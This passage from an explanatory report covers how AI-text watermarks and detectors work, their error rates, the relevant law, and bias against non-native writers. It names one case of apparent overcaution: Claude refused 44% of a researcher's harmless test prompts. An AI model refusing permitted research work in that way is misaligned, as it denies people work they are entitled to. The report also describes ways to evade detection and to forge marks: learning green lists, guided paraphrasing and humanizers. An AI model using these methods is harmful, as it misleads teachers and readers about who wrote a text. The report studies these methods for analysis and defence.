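The shortcut makes false positives look rarer than they are, by a factor of about 20 in the second row. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) therefore uses a binomial test. The choice of method seldom changes whether a text is flagged. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4, for which the normal curve gives a false positive rate of about 1 in 30,000. At that threshold the detector would flag the text with 90 green tokens but not the one with 70.

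Both calculations assume that the writer did not know the key and that every token is an independent draw. Repeated phrases break the second assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a person's article about Obama gains a green token each time the full name appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair only once, or using more than one preceding token to choose the lists.

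In one test, the small open model OPT-1.3B generated about 500 watermarked passages of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary green and δ = 2. Unmarked text would average 100 green tokens per passage, and the marked passages averaged 159.5. The detector flagged passages with more than about 128 green tokens, which caught 98.4% of the marked ones. Most of those it missed were predictable text, often human writing that the model had reproduced from its training data.

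### Schemes that leave the average output unchanged

A larger δ makes the green-list mark easier to detect, but it also pushes the model towards words it would not otherwise have chosen. Another family of schemes avoids this by leaving the model's probabilities unchanged and using the key only to replace the random numbers that decide which word is drawn. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces these schemes to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

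SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind scheme that Dathathri and colleagues describe, chooses tokens with a tournament. In a one-round tournament, the software draws two candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities. It uses the key and the preceding few tokens to assign every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1, each equally likely. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and a coin toss settles ties.

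Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 70% and "large" 30%. The key can number the two words in four equally likely ways.

| Number for "big" | Number for "large" | Chance that "big" wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |
| 1 | 0 | 91% |
| 0 | 1 | 49% |

In the third row, "large" wins only if both candidates are "large", which happens 9% of the time. In the fourth, "big" wins only if both are "big", which happens 49% of the time. Across the four rows, the chance of "big" averages exactly 70%, the model's own probability. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the general theorem that the average matches the model's own probability for any probabilities and any number of rounds.

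The detector looks up the number the key gave each token in the text and averages these numbers. Unmarked text averages 0.5. In the example, the winning word's number averages 0.605, because words with a 1 win more often. A real tournament has several rounds, each with its own set of numbers, and every round adds evidence. According to *MirrorMark* (2026), a tournament of *L* rounds starts with 2 to the power *L* candidates, which pair off until one remains. When the model is 99.9% sure of the next word, the average for a single round is only 0.5005, so a predictable word carries almost no mark.

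The guarantee covers one response at a time. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), several answers to the same prompt are more alike than they otherwise would be if the key is fixed. SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked if the same few preceding tokens have already occurred in the response. It also has a second mode that produces a stronger signal but loses the guarantee and some quality.

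Dathathri and colleagues tested the scheme on about 20 million live Gemini responses, giving some users watermarked answers and others ordinary ones. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down did not differ significantly, which is good evidence that the watermark does not annoy users. However, Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran the test itself, published only aggregate results, and used the mode in which equal quality is already mathematically guaranteed. The test also measured only users' ratings, not how often a detector finds the watermark.

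Nemecek and colleagues tested detection on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the public version of SynthID-Text in its quality-preserving mode. OpenAI published figures for its own scheme, textGrain, and Rijo (2026) summarised them in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. The table compares both sets of results with the green-list result.

| Scheme and material | False positive rate | Caught at 200 tokens | Caught at 400 tokens |
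|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, news-style text (Kirchenbauer and colleagues) | about 1 in 30,000 | 98.4% | not reported |
| SynthID-Text, answers to open questions (Nemecek and colleagues) | 1 in 100 | 39% | 56–59% |
| textGrain, psychology text (OpenAI) | 1 in 100 | about 80% | about 95% |

The models and texts differed, so the table does not rank the schemes. Nemecek and colleagues also used the simplest available detector, and SynthID-Text's trained one may do better. Still, the green-list scheme caught the most text at by far the strictest threshold, as one would expect of a scheme that can change the model's probabilities. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes OpenAI's design as a mixture of the two approaches. The design explicitly limits how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use up, which makes the output less repetitive and the watermark harder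 to find.

### Why a watermark's false positive rate can be calculated

A watermark's false positive rate depends on a key that its owner chose at random, so it is the same for any kind of human writing. The US Constitution, which both perplexity and Binoculars misclassified as machine-written, has the same expected share of green tokens as a private diary. The owner can therefore set a threshold for one false positive in a million without collecting a million human texts. A tester can only estimate a classifier's false positive rate from its mistakes on a large sample of human texts, because that rate depends on how people write.

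The randomness in the test comes from the choice of key, which the provider makes once. After that, every text has a fixed score. If an essay written by a person reaches z = 4 by chance, every check with that key will give the same score, so repeating the test won't correct the error.

The calculation also requires a score whose behaviour on unmarked text is known exactly. The count of green tokens and SynthID-Text's simple average both qualify. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) notes that there is no exact formula for how SynthID-Text's weighted average behaves on unmarked text. SynthID-Text's most elaborate detector is a small trained model, so its errors have to be measured like any other classifier's. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival scheme, rejects that detector for legal and regulatory uses, where a false positive can be a wrongful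 accusation, and uses a z-score instead.

Outsiders cannot yet benefit much from this advantage. Nemecek and colleagues found that no company had disclosed how it calibrates the detector for its deployed watermark. OpenAI's figures use a target false positive rate of 1%, about 300 times the rate Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose. When the signal in a short text is weak, a provider must accept either a loose threshold or a low detection rate.

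A calculated false positive rate covers only texts that contain no marked words. If a chatbot rewrites parts of a person's essay, the essay does contain the mark, so a detector that finds it has made no error. Anthropic states that its mark does not show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

### Texts that carry no mark

A watermark detector finds only the watermark it has the key for. Anthropic's detector, for example, would give the same answer for a ChatGPT essay as for one a student wrote. Nemecek and colleagues report that each company uses its own scheme and keys, and that no shared service checks for all the companies' watermarks.

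Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a larger gap. The software that draws the tokens adds the watermark, and the person running the model controls that software. Google offers SynthID Text as free code for Transformers, a popular library for running such models, and users choose whether to apply the watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites research on training a model to produce the watermark itself, which puts it in the weights. However, anyone who downloads the model can still train the weights further.

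Short or predictable texts also carry too little signal. In Nemecek and colleagues' test, detection on code was close to guessing, with an AUROC of 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. OpenAI found substantially lower detection rates for mathematics than for psychology. When Claude only corrects a person's grammar, it may choose too few words for the mark to be detectable. Rewriting or translating a marked text can also remove the mark.

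### Who holds the key

If a provider published its watermark key, anyone could check a text, but also forge or strip the mark. Providers therefore keep their keys secret and decide who may use the detector. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, as it stood in early December 2026, describes a private preview open to regulators, journalists, researchers, educational organisations and some companies. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case, and its detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. A university might get access to one or both, but an individual teacher or an accused student has no simple way to run a check. Nemecek and colleagues add that someone wrongly flagged by a detector can dispute the result only through the company that produced it.

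Fairoze, Garg and Jha used cryptography to build a publicly detectable watermark, which the provider creates with a private key and anyone can verify with a public key. The public key does not let anyone forge the watermark.

Outsiders can try to find a watermark without the key, but the results are hard to interpret. Desyatirikov tried this on Claude in September 2026. The published test asks a model to finish a sentence with one of four words, and varies the digits just before the choice. If a watermark depends on the preceding tokens, the model's preferred word should change with the digits, and the pattern should be the same whatever the rest of the sentence says. The test did not detect a watermark in any of ten set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

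One possible reason is that the test prompt contained the digits, and some versions of SynthID-Text may leave a token unmarked when the words before it have already appeared in the prompt. Desyatirikov then made the model assemble the digits itself. The share of the preferred word varied by up to 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points on two Claude models that were not yet marked. But Claude refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others, which broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance. The share also varied by 59 points in an unmarked open model.

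The best evidence came in November, after Anthropic had begun to watermark Sonnet 5, one of the two comparison models. Sonnet 5's shift rose from 12 to 47 points and followed nearly the same pattern as Fable's. The other comparison model, Haiku 4.5, still showed no shift, although Anthropic lists it as watermarked too. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation of Fable's behaviour, but says only the provider's detector can confirm it.

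### Forged marks

Spoofing means putting a provider's watermark on a text that its model did not write. It invalidates the false positive calculation, which assumes that the words were chosen independently of the key. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), by Jovanović and colleagues, studies how an attacker can do this without the key.

An attacker could forge the green-list watermark by first working out which words are green. After the word "the", a marked model favours the same part of the vocabulary every time. An attacker who collects thousands of its answers can count which words follow "the" more often than in ordinary writing, and do the same for other common words, to build an approximate copy of the green lists. The attacker then takes a text that a person wrote and replaces some words with green synonyms. In the 200-token example, a text written by a person has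 about 50 green tokens and a z above 4 requires 75, so an attacker with accurate lists would need to change about 25 of the 200 tokens, or one in eight, from red to green.

Basing each list on several preceding tokens makes the lists harder to learn, because each combination of tokens occurs less often. It also makes the watermark easier to damage, because changing one word changes the lists for several of the words after it. One variant of the green-list scheme uses the same list at every position, which Nemecek and colleagues describe as giving up some protection against reverse engineering to gain resistance to editing.

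A forger doesn't always need the lists. Somebody who wants to discredit a writer could ask Claude to reword the writer's article, which would put a genuine mark on the new version, and then circulate that version as the original. The detector would not catch this, though the writer could prove it with a dated copy of the real article. In a May 2026 study of marking techniques, the European Commission (2026) treated how hard a mark is to learn and forge as part of its reliability.

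### Which providers mark text in late 2026

OpenAI had a working text watermark by 2024 and chose not to release it. The Decoder (2024) reported the company's reasons: users could easily get round it, it might stigmatise non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English, and even a low false positive rate would produce many errors over a large volume of text. Google was the first large provider to watermark text at scale, with SynthID-Text in Gemini from 2024. Two other providers followed in 2026 because of European law.

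| Provider | What it marks | Who can check for the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's consumer products since 2024 | No public tool as of September 2026 |
| Anthropic | All Claude models launched since August 2, 2026, and most older ones; worldwide, with no way to turn it off | Approved organisations |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU, rolling out from October 2026; optional for developers worldwide | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

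Anthropic watermarks text everywhere because, it says, it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. By early December 2026 its list of watermarked models had 19 entries, going back to Claude Opus 3. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the sampling settings. OpenAI decided against watermarking text globally by default, so an essay that a student in New York or London generates with ChatGPT will normally have no watermark.

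Meta and Microsoft have signed the same European code of practice as these three companies, according to the magazine Information Age. The code accepts several techniques, including watermarking, so a company's signature does not show that its text already carries a watermark.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty covers text as well as images, audio and video, and took effect on August 2, 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave systems already on the market until December 2, 2026, to comply, a deadline that has now passed (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

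The Act does not demand a mark that always works, because it limits the duty by technical feasibility, cost, the limits of each kind of content, and the state of the art (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, *Watermarking*, 2026). The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which commits its roughly 190 signatory organisations to provide detection systems. The United Nations University notes that the code excludes texts of under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, an exclusion that would cover many social media posts and product reviews.

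The EU AI Act separates the duty to mark AI-generated text from the duty to tell readers about it. A company that publishes such text on matters of public interest must label it, but the think tank CEPA notes an exception for text that a person has genuinely reviewed or edited. A newspaper can therefore print an article written entirely by AI without a visible label if an editor has checked it. The Act also exempts text that a model has only proofread from marking, but Claude's mark may appear in it anyway, as Stan (2026) reported in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*. Whether a particular document carries a detectable mark therefore does not show whether the law required a mark or a label.

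The United States has no federal requirement to watermark AI-generated content, according to CEPA. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to offer detection tools and to embed disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, go further than the American ones and require both visible and hidden labels.

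## What paraphrasing and editing do to detection

Most of the detection rates so far are for machine text exactly as a model produced it. People often reword such text, by hand or with software, before they hand it in or post it. Others have a model reword text they wrote themselves. Rewording weakens every signal that detectors use, but some more than others.

### Why rewording weakens each signal

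Probability tests such as Binoculars flag text with predictable wording. A synonym is usually less probable than the word the model chose, so swapping one in makes the text look more human. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) used software to replace some words with synonyms in both human and machine texts. With each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, the swaps cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30% and Fast-DetectGPT's from 69% to 22%. The swaps also made the human texts look more human, but Binoculars' scores for machine texts moved more than twice as far.

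Trained classifiers respond to style, including sentence structure and rhythm as well as vocabulary, so single-word swaps lower their detection rates less. The two classifiers in the same test caught few machine texts to begin with, and their rates fell from 24% to 16% and from 23% to 17%. A full rewrite also changes the sentences, and can produce prose unlike anything in the classifier's training data. But if a language model does the rewriting, a detector may recognise that model's style.

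A watermark detector counts marked words, and someone who rewords a text without the key replaces some of them with words that are marked only by chance. In the earlier green-list example, a 200-token text with 90 green tokens had a z-score of 6.5. Because the preceding token determines each green list, a token reliably keeps its mark only if it and the token before it both survive. If rewording leaves half of these pairs intact, those 100 tokens still include about 45 green ones, and the other 100 include about 25 by chance. The total of 70 gives a z-score of 3.3, below the threshold of 4. A text twice as long with the same proportion of pairs intact would score 4.6, so the detector would still flag it.

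### DIPPER and the search of stored outputs

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) showed in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* that the first generation of detectors performed badly on reworded text. They built DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with 11 billion parameters, and trained it on paragraphs from foreign novels, each in two different English translations. Earlier paraphrasers mostly handled one sentence at a time, while DIPPER rewrites whole paragraphs and can reorder their content.

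The table shows detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%, before and after DIPPER's heaviest rewriting. GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, wrote the original texts as continuations of Wikipedia passages.

| Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | 100% | 57% |
| DetectGPT | 70% | 5% |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 22% | 15% |
| GPTZero, 2023 version | 14% | 1% |

On an automatic measure of meaning, 94% of these paraphrases were at least as close to the original as human paraphrases typically are. The watermark held up best. OpenAI's classifier and GPTZero missed most of the machine texts even before paraphrasing, so their detection rates could not fall much further.

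Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence in which the company that runs a model stores all of the model's outputs and lets anyone compare a text with them. A paraphrase keeps the content of the original, so it should still resemble the stored copy. With 15 million stored outputs and a false positive rate of 1%, this method caught 97% of paraphrased passages in the style of old books and 80% of those in the style of Wikipedia. It worked poorly on very short texts, catching fewer than a quarter of 20-word passages.

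A larger store is more likely to contain an output that resembles a person's text by coincidence. The detection rate for Wikipedia-style passages fell from 90% to 80% as the store grew from one million outputs to 15 million, and a popular chatbot could add millions a day. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that storing every answer creates a privacy risk and that the method cannot cover models people run themselves. The method can also flag permitted help such as proofreading, because a student's corrected essay goes into the store and a later search would match it as readily as an essay the chatbot wrote.

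By 2026, the paraphraser DIPPER was much less effective at evading detection. Shill and Nandi ran it once over each text and tested nine detectors. Binoculars' detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell only from 74% to 68%, while its AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Shill and Nandi explain that the paraphraser leaves its own signature, which makes the scores of machine texts more alike. The detection rate fell for all nine detectors, but AUROC rose for five, so AUROC alone would suggest that paraphrasing helped those five.

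### Guided paraphrasing and humanizers

Paraphrasing designed to evade detection lowers detection rates far more than ordinary paraphrasing does. Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, used one detector's scores to steer a paraphrasing model, then tested the results on eight freely available detectors, including two for watermarks. At a 1% false positive rate, ordinary paraphrasing raised Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate by 15%, but guided paraphrasing cut it by 99%. Across the eight detectors, guided paraphrasing cut detection rates by an average of 88%. The guidance came from an old OpenAI classifier, but it also worked against detectors of quite different designs. Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors all converge on a similar model of human writing, so text that passes one tends to pass the others. They did not test commercial products. Automated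 ratings showed only a slight loss of quality in most cases.

Humanizers are a similar service sold to the public. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools. All three work for Pangram, so they had an interest in showing that a detector can handle humanized text. They tested detectors on AI-written student essays before and after humanizing, at a false positive rate of 5%.

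| Detector | Plain AI essays caught | Humanized AI essays caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 99.7% | 60.0% |
| Binoculars | 94.2% | 28.2% |
| Pangram's test model, before retraining | 100% | 95.7% |
| Pangram's test model, after retraining | 100% | 98.3% |

The retraining data included a small amount of humanized text, less than 1% of the total. Some of this text was human essays that had been through a humanizer, labelled as human so that the model would not learn to treat a humanizer's traces as proof of AI authorship. At the model's default threshold, the detection rate on humanized essays rose from 73% to 97%, but the false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 3.4%, or from about 3 to about 34 of every 1,000 human essays.

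Karr and colleagues ran Gemini's versions of their scientific abstracts through the humanizer Undetectable AI. Before humanizing, Pangram missed between 13% and 19% of these versions and GPTZero between 38% and 44%. After humanizing, both missed more than 96%. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts still had the right scientific meaning.

But the same humanizer, Undetectable AI, did badly a few months later. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, analysed the October 2026 round of a public leaderboard, in which seven commercial detectors scored the output of 11 humanizers. On average, the detectors gave Undetectable AI's texts a 0.13 probability of being human, the lowest of the 11, while the most successful tool's texts averaged 0.96. The leaderboard used essays, emails, blog posts and similar texts rather than abstracts, and both the humanizer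 and the detectors may have changed between the two tests. A result for one humanizer against one detector can evidently go out of date within months, and it may not apply to another genre. In Jabarian and Imas's 2025 test of StealthGPT, results differed greatly between detectors.

Humanizers also damage the content. Wang and colleagues tested whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived rewriting by 11 tools. Depending on the tool, 35% to 65% of the texts that contained such details had at least one changed or dropped. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. These rates are based on about 20 texts per tool and come from an automatic checker. A second AI system audited a sample of the checker's findings and disagreed with about one in six. Still, a teacher who knows the subject may notice a wrong date or an invented name in an essay that software doesn't flag. Style can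 also give such text away, since Russell and colleagues' expert panel caught every article that a model had written to sound human.

### Watermarks after paraphrasing

Masrour and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on 1,000 watermarked texts of 200 tokens from a small Google model. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 66.5% of them before DIPPER paraphrased them and 1.5% afterward, barely above the rate for unmarked text. The detector for the green-list watermark still caught 57% of texts after DIPPER's heaviest paraphrasing, but those texts were longer and the watermark was stronger. According to Rijo's summary of OpenAI's figures, detection of textGrain also falls steeply, to 17% once a quarter of the words have changed.

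These losses apply when someone rewords the text without using a watermarked model. If a watermarked chatbot paraphrases the text, the new version carries that chatbot's watermark. As more providers watermark their output, fewer commercial chatbots will produce unmarked paraphrases, but people can still use open-weight models or reword by hand.

### Whether detection has a theoretical limit

Sadasivan and colleagues argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that even the best possible detector must get worse as machine text becomes more like human text. Their argument uses the total variation distance (TV) between two sources of text, which is the largest difference between their probabilities of producing a text from any given set. If TV is 0.3, a machine's text falls into any given set, such as all texts that contain the word "delve", at most 30 percentage points more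 often than a person's.

A detector with a threshold marks out one such set, the texts it flags. Its detection rate can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV:

detection rate ≤ min(1, false positive rate + TV).

The area under this limit is the highest AUROC that any detector can reach. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives the resulting formula:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.3, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045 = 0.755. At a false positive rate of 1%, the kind of threshold universities need, no detector could catch more than 31% of machine texts. If TV were 0.9, the AUROC could be as high as 0.995.

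The formula is a theorem, but it does not determine how large TV is. The claim that TV shrinks as models improve is a prediction about the models. The inequality also puts a lower bound on TV. If a detector catches 99% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%, TV is at least 0.98 on that material. Pangram's error-free results on basic prompts in Epoch AI's test therefore mean that TV must still be close to 1 for ordinary chatbot prose. It could be much lower for text reworked to evade detection. Sadasivan and colleagues add that a watermark can keep TV high, which makes accurate detection possible.

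Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the limit applies to a single sample, and that more samples from the same source make detection easier. Suppose a feature appears in 65% of a machine's posts and 35% of a person's, and the two sources are otherwise identical, so TV is 0.3. One post is weak evidence. Among 100 independent posts, the machine would average 65 with the feature and the person 35, each with a standard deviation of about 4.8. A rule that flags any account with more than 50 such posts would miss the machine about once in a thousand times, and would wrongly flag the person about as often. If TV were 0.1, the same accuracy would take roughly nine times as many posts.

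The reply assumes that all the samples come from the same source and that TV is above zero. Its simplest form also assumes that the samples are independent, though *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that Chakraborty and colleagues derived a result for dependent samples too. A moderator with an account's full history may come close to meeting these conditions. A marker usually has one essay, whose sentences depend on one another, and a student may have written some of them and a chatbot the rest.

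Krishna and colleagues point out that the limit does not apply to their search of stored outputs, because the search uses information from outside the text. Even if a model wrote exactly like a person, its text would still match the stored copy.

Similarly, if a paraphraser's output is close to human writing, a watermark detector has to flag a lot of human writing or miss a lot of paraphrased text. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved that "strong" watermarks, which nobody without the key could remove without clearly damaging the text, are impossible under two assumptions. The attacker must be able to judge whether a changed text is still good, and to make small changes that often preserve quality and that, over many repetitions, can lead to any other good version of the text. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the type of watermark.

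The second assumption is plausible for an essay, which has a huge number of acceptable wordings, and less so for a text that has only a few. The proof shows that a determined person can remove a watermark, but watermarks can still be useful against people who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged.

### Human drafts that a model has polished

Polishing makes a human text's wording more like a model's, and detectors respond inconsistently. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, started from 1,800 human texts and had four open models write a version from scratch, rewrite that version, and rewrite the human text. The table shows the share each detector flagged when its threshold was set to flag 1% of untouched human texts.

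| Detector | Machine text | Machine text, rewritten by the same model | Human text, rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |

The last column means that these detectors miss 69% to 85% of the students who use AI rewriting in a course that bans it. In a course that allows it, they wrongly flag 15% to 31% of the students who use it, compared with 1% of those who don't.

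Much lighter edits can also trigger a detector. For *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had five models polish 300 human texts from before the spread of language models to different degrees. When GPT-4o was prompted to make extremely minor changes, the detectors flagged between 10% and 75% of the results. When Llama 2 7B, an older and smaller model, was given the same instruction, Pangram flagged 43% and GPTZero 65%. Most of the detectors had false positive rates of 1% to 8% on the untouched texts. The products have changed since, and the small model may have edited more than it was told to.

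Many detectors could not distinguish light polishing from heavy polishing. One classifier flagged 48% of texts with minor changes and 52% of those with major ones. The choice of chatbot mattered more. Detectors flagged an average of 46% of the texts polished by Llama 2 and 23% of those polished by DeepSeek-V3, so two students who asked for the same small corrections could get different results if they used different models.

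Chatbots used as detectors also become less accurate when a machine polishes human writing. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), GPT-4o correctly judged 99% of untouched human articles. That fell to 95% when Llama 3 70B polished a tenth of each article, and to 87% when it polished a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by almost half on articles polished by Llama.

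With newer models, the error can go the other way. Wang and colleagues had two 2026 models rewrite passages by American government agencies in deliberately stereotyped AI prose, full of phrases such as "Furthermore" and "It is worth noting that". A human reader would probably find the rewrites more machine-like than the originals, but Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT scored them as more human, with AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39. Removing differences in line breaks did not change this result, and nobody has explained it.

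When Shill and Nandi had software translate human texts into another language and back, the classifier RADAR flagged 37% of them as machine-written, at a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts. One simple probability test flagged 98% of human texts that contained invisible characters, which take up no space on the page. Stripping out the characters before scoring brought the rate back to 1%.

### Measuring how much a model has edited

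A detector that reported the degree of editing would suit most university rules better than one that gave a yes-or-no verdict, but style features alone are a weak basis for such a detector. Shan and colleagues found that editing makes a text's vocabulary only slightly more varied and its spread of words less even, whereas generated text scores well above human text on both measures. Style features can therefore separate edited text from generated text much better than from human text.

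EditLens, a model built by Thai and colleagues, estimates how much AI has edited a text without seeing the original. They had language models edit human texts using 303 different prompts and measured how much each result differed from its original. They then trained EditLens to predict that difference. To check the measure against human judgment, they asked three people with long experience of AI text which of two edited versions a model had changed more. Agreement between these readers and the automatic measure was moderate, at 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90% accuracy.

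Very different kinds of editing can get the same score for how much a model changed a text. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calculates this score by multiplying scope, the share of words that the model changed, by intensity, how much it changed them on average. If a chatbot lightly rephrases 80% of a student's words, with an average intensity of 0.25, the score is 0.2. If it leaves the student's words alone but adds new sentences that make up 20% of the text, with an intensity of 1, the score is also 0.2. Many teachers would accept the light rephrasing but object to the added sentences.

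MixDetect estimates the scope and intensity of AI editing for each word. It ranked an edited word above an unedited one 88.5% of the time. For whole texts, its estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with the true scope and 0.64 with the true intensity. On Saha and Feizi's texts, its overall score had a correlation of 0.58 with the degree of polishing requested in the prompt, compared with 0.47 for EditLens. Scores like these are precise enough to show that one group of essays had more AI editing than another, but not that one student went slightly over a limit.

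### Writers who expect a detector

Detection may also change how people write. In Tabach's experiment, writers who were warned to expect a detector averaged 3.0 exchanges with the chatbot per piece, compared with 2.4 for the others, and spent about two minutes longer on each piece. Judges slightly preferred their work. Some of the warned writers wrote a piece without the chatbot, which none of the unwarned writers did. But most people in both groups handed in text that matched one of the chatbot's answers almost word for word.

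The evidence for the judges' preference is weaker than the number of judgments suggests, because all the judgments concern 41 pieces by 21 people and the significance test treats them as independent. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges chose that writer's two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without those pieces, the preference falls from 54% to 52%. The writers also faced no penalty if a detector flagged their work, unlike students with a grade at stake.

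## Errors against non-native and disabled writers

A detector's overall false positive rate can be low even when the rate for one group of writers is much higher. Suppose a tenth of a university's students write in a second language, and a detector wrongly flags 8% of their essays but only 0.2% of everyone else's. The overall rate is just under 1%, which looks acceptable, yet second-language writers wrote about four in five of the wrongly flagged essays.

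### The TOEFL essays

The best-known evidence of such a gap comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). In March 2023 they ran seven detectors, including GPTZero, Originality.ai and OpenAI's old GPT-2 classifier, on two sets of human essays. One set was 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written in 2020 or earlier for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14.

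Seven AI detectors wrongly flagged 91 TOEFL essays as machine-written at an average rate of 61.2%, compared with 5.2% for American essays. Of the TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Individual detectors' false positive rates ranged from 48% to 76% on the TOEFL essays and from 0% to 12% on the American ones, according to AI Weirdness' *Don't use AI detectors for anything important*.

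Liang and colleagues attribute these errors to low perplexity, a measure of how hard each next word is for a language model to predict. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler grammar, which makes their writing more predictable. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. Liang and colleagues also examined 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference with submissions due before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even among papers with similar review ratings.

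To test the explanation, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average false positive rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%, and only one essay was still flagged by seven detectors. The new versions contained ChatGPT's words, so a detector that recognised machine writing should have flagged more of them. They also had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, which raised the rate from 5.2% to 56.7%. This result is weaker evidence, because the detectors may have been responding partly to ChatGPT's wording.

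### How far the 2023 result reaches

Liang and colleagues called their work a pilot study and listed its limits. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on the old GPT-2 model. The two groups also differed in more than their first language, since the TOEFL writers were taking or preparing for a language exam, while the American group were schoolchildren answering other questions. Essays from a Chinese forum are weak evidence about writers whose first language is Spanish or Arabic. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023), a critique of detection software, concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to assert bias, although it found bias plausible for any detector that uses perplexity.

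The task can change a detector's score even if the writer stays the same. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, had four families of language models write Russian texts for 45 tasks, and varied only the wording of each task. All four measures of machine-likeness changed with the wording, three in one direction and one in the other. Some of the gap between the TOEFL writers and the eighth-graders may therefore come from what they were asked to write.

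The differences between the groups cannot explain everything, though. When ChatGPT enriched the wording of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell by about 50 percentage points, even though the writers, topics and exam stayed the same. The experiment shows that plain wording triggered the detectors of early 2023, but not how often current detectors make the same mistake.

### Later tests on learners of English

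Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran the same essays through Plagramme, a commercial detector available in 2025. It wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is less than half the error rate of the best detector in 2023, but still too high for a university to accept. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with the essays' perplexity, so something else about the TOEFL essays must have caused the remaining errors, and nobody has identified it.

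Vendors and test companies have reported smaller gaps. Turnitin tested its own detector in 2023 and found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026). ETS, the company behind the TOEFL, trained detectors on a large collection of test essays, and *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) reports that these were not necessarily biased against non-native writers. Hao works at ETS and co-wrote the studies. The conditions were also unusually favourable, since an exam has fixed questions, supervised candidates and thousands of genuine answers to train on.

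*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) covers the largest independent set of detectors and essays. The researchers ran 16 freely available detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, about a quarter of whom were still learning English. They work for Pindrop, which sells deepfake detection, but none of the detectors were Pindrop's. Because learners may write shorter or more predictable essays, the researchers adjusted for length and perplexity as well as gender, race and family income.

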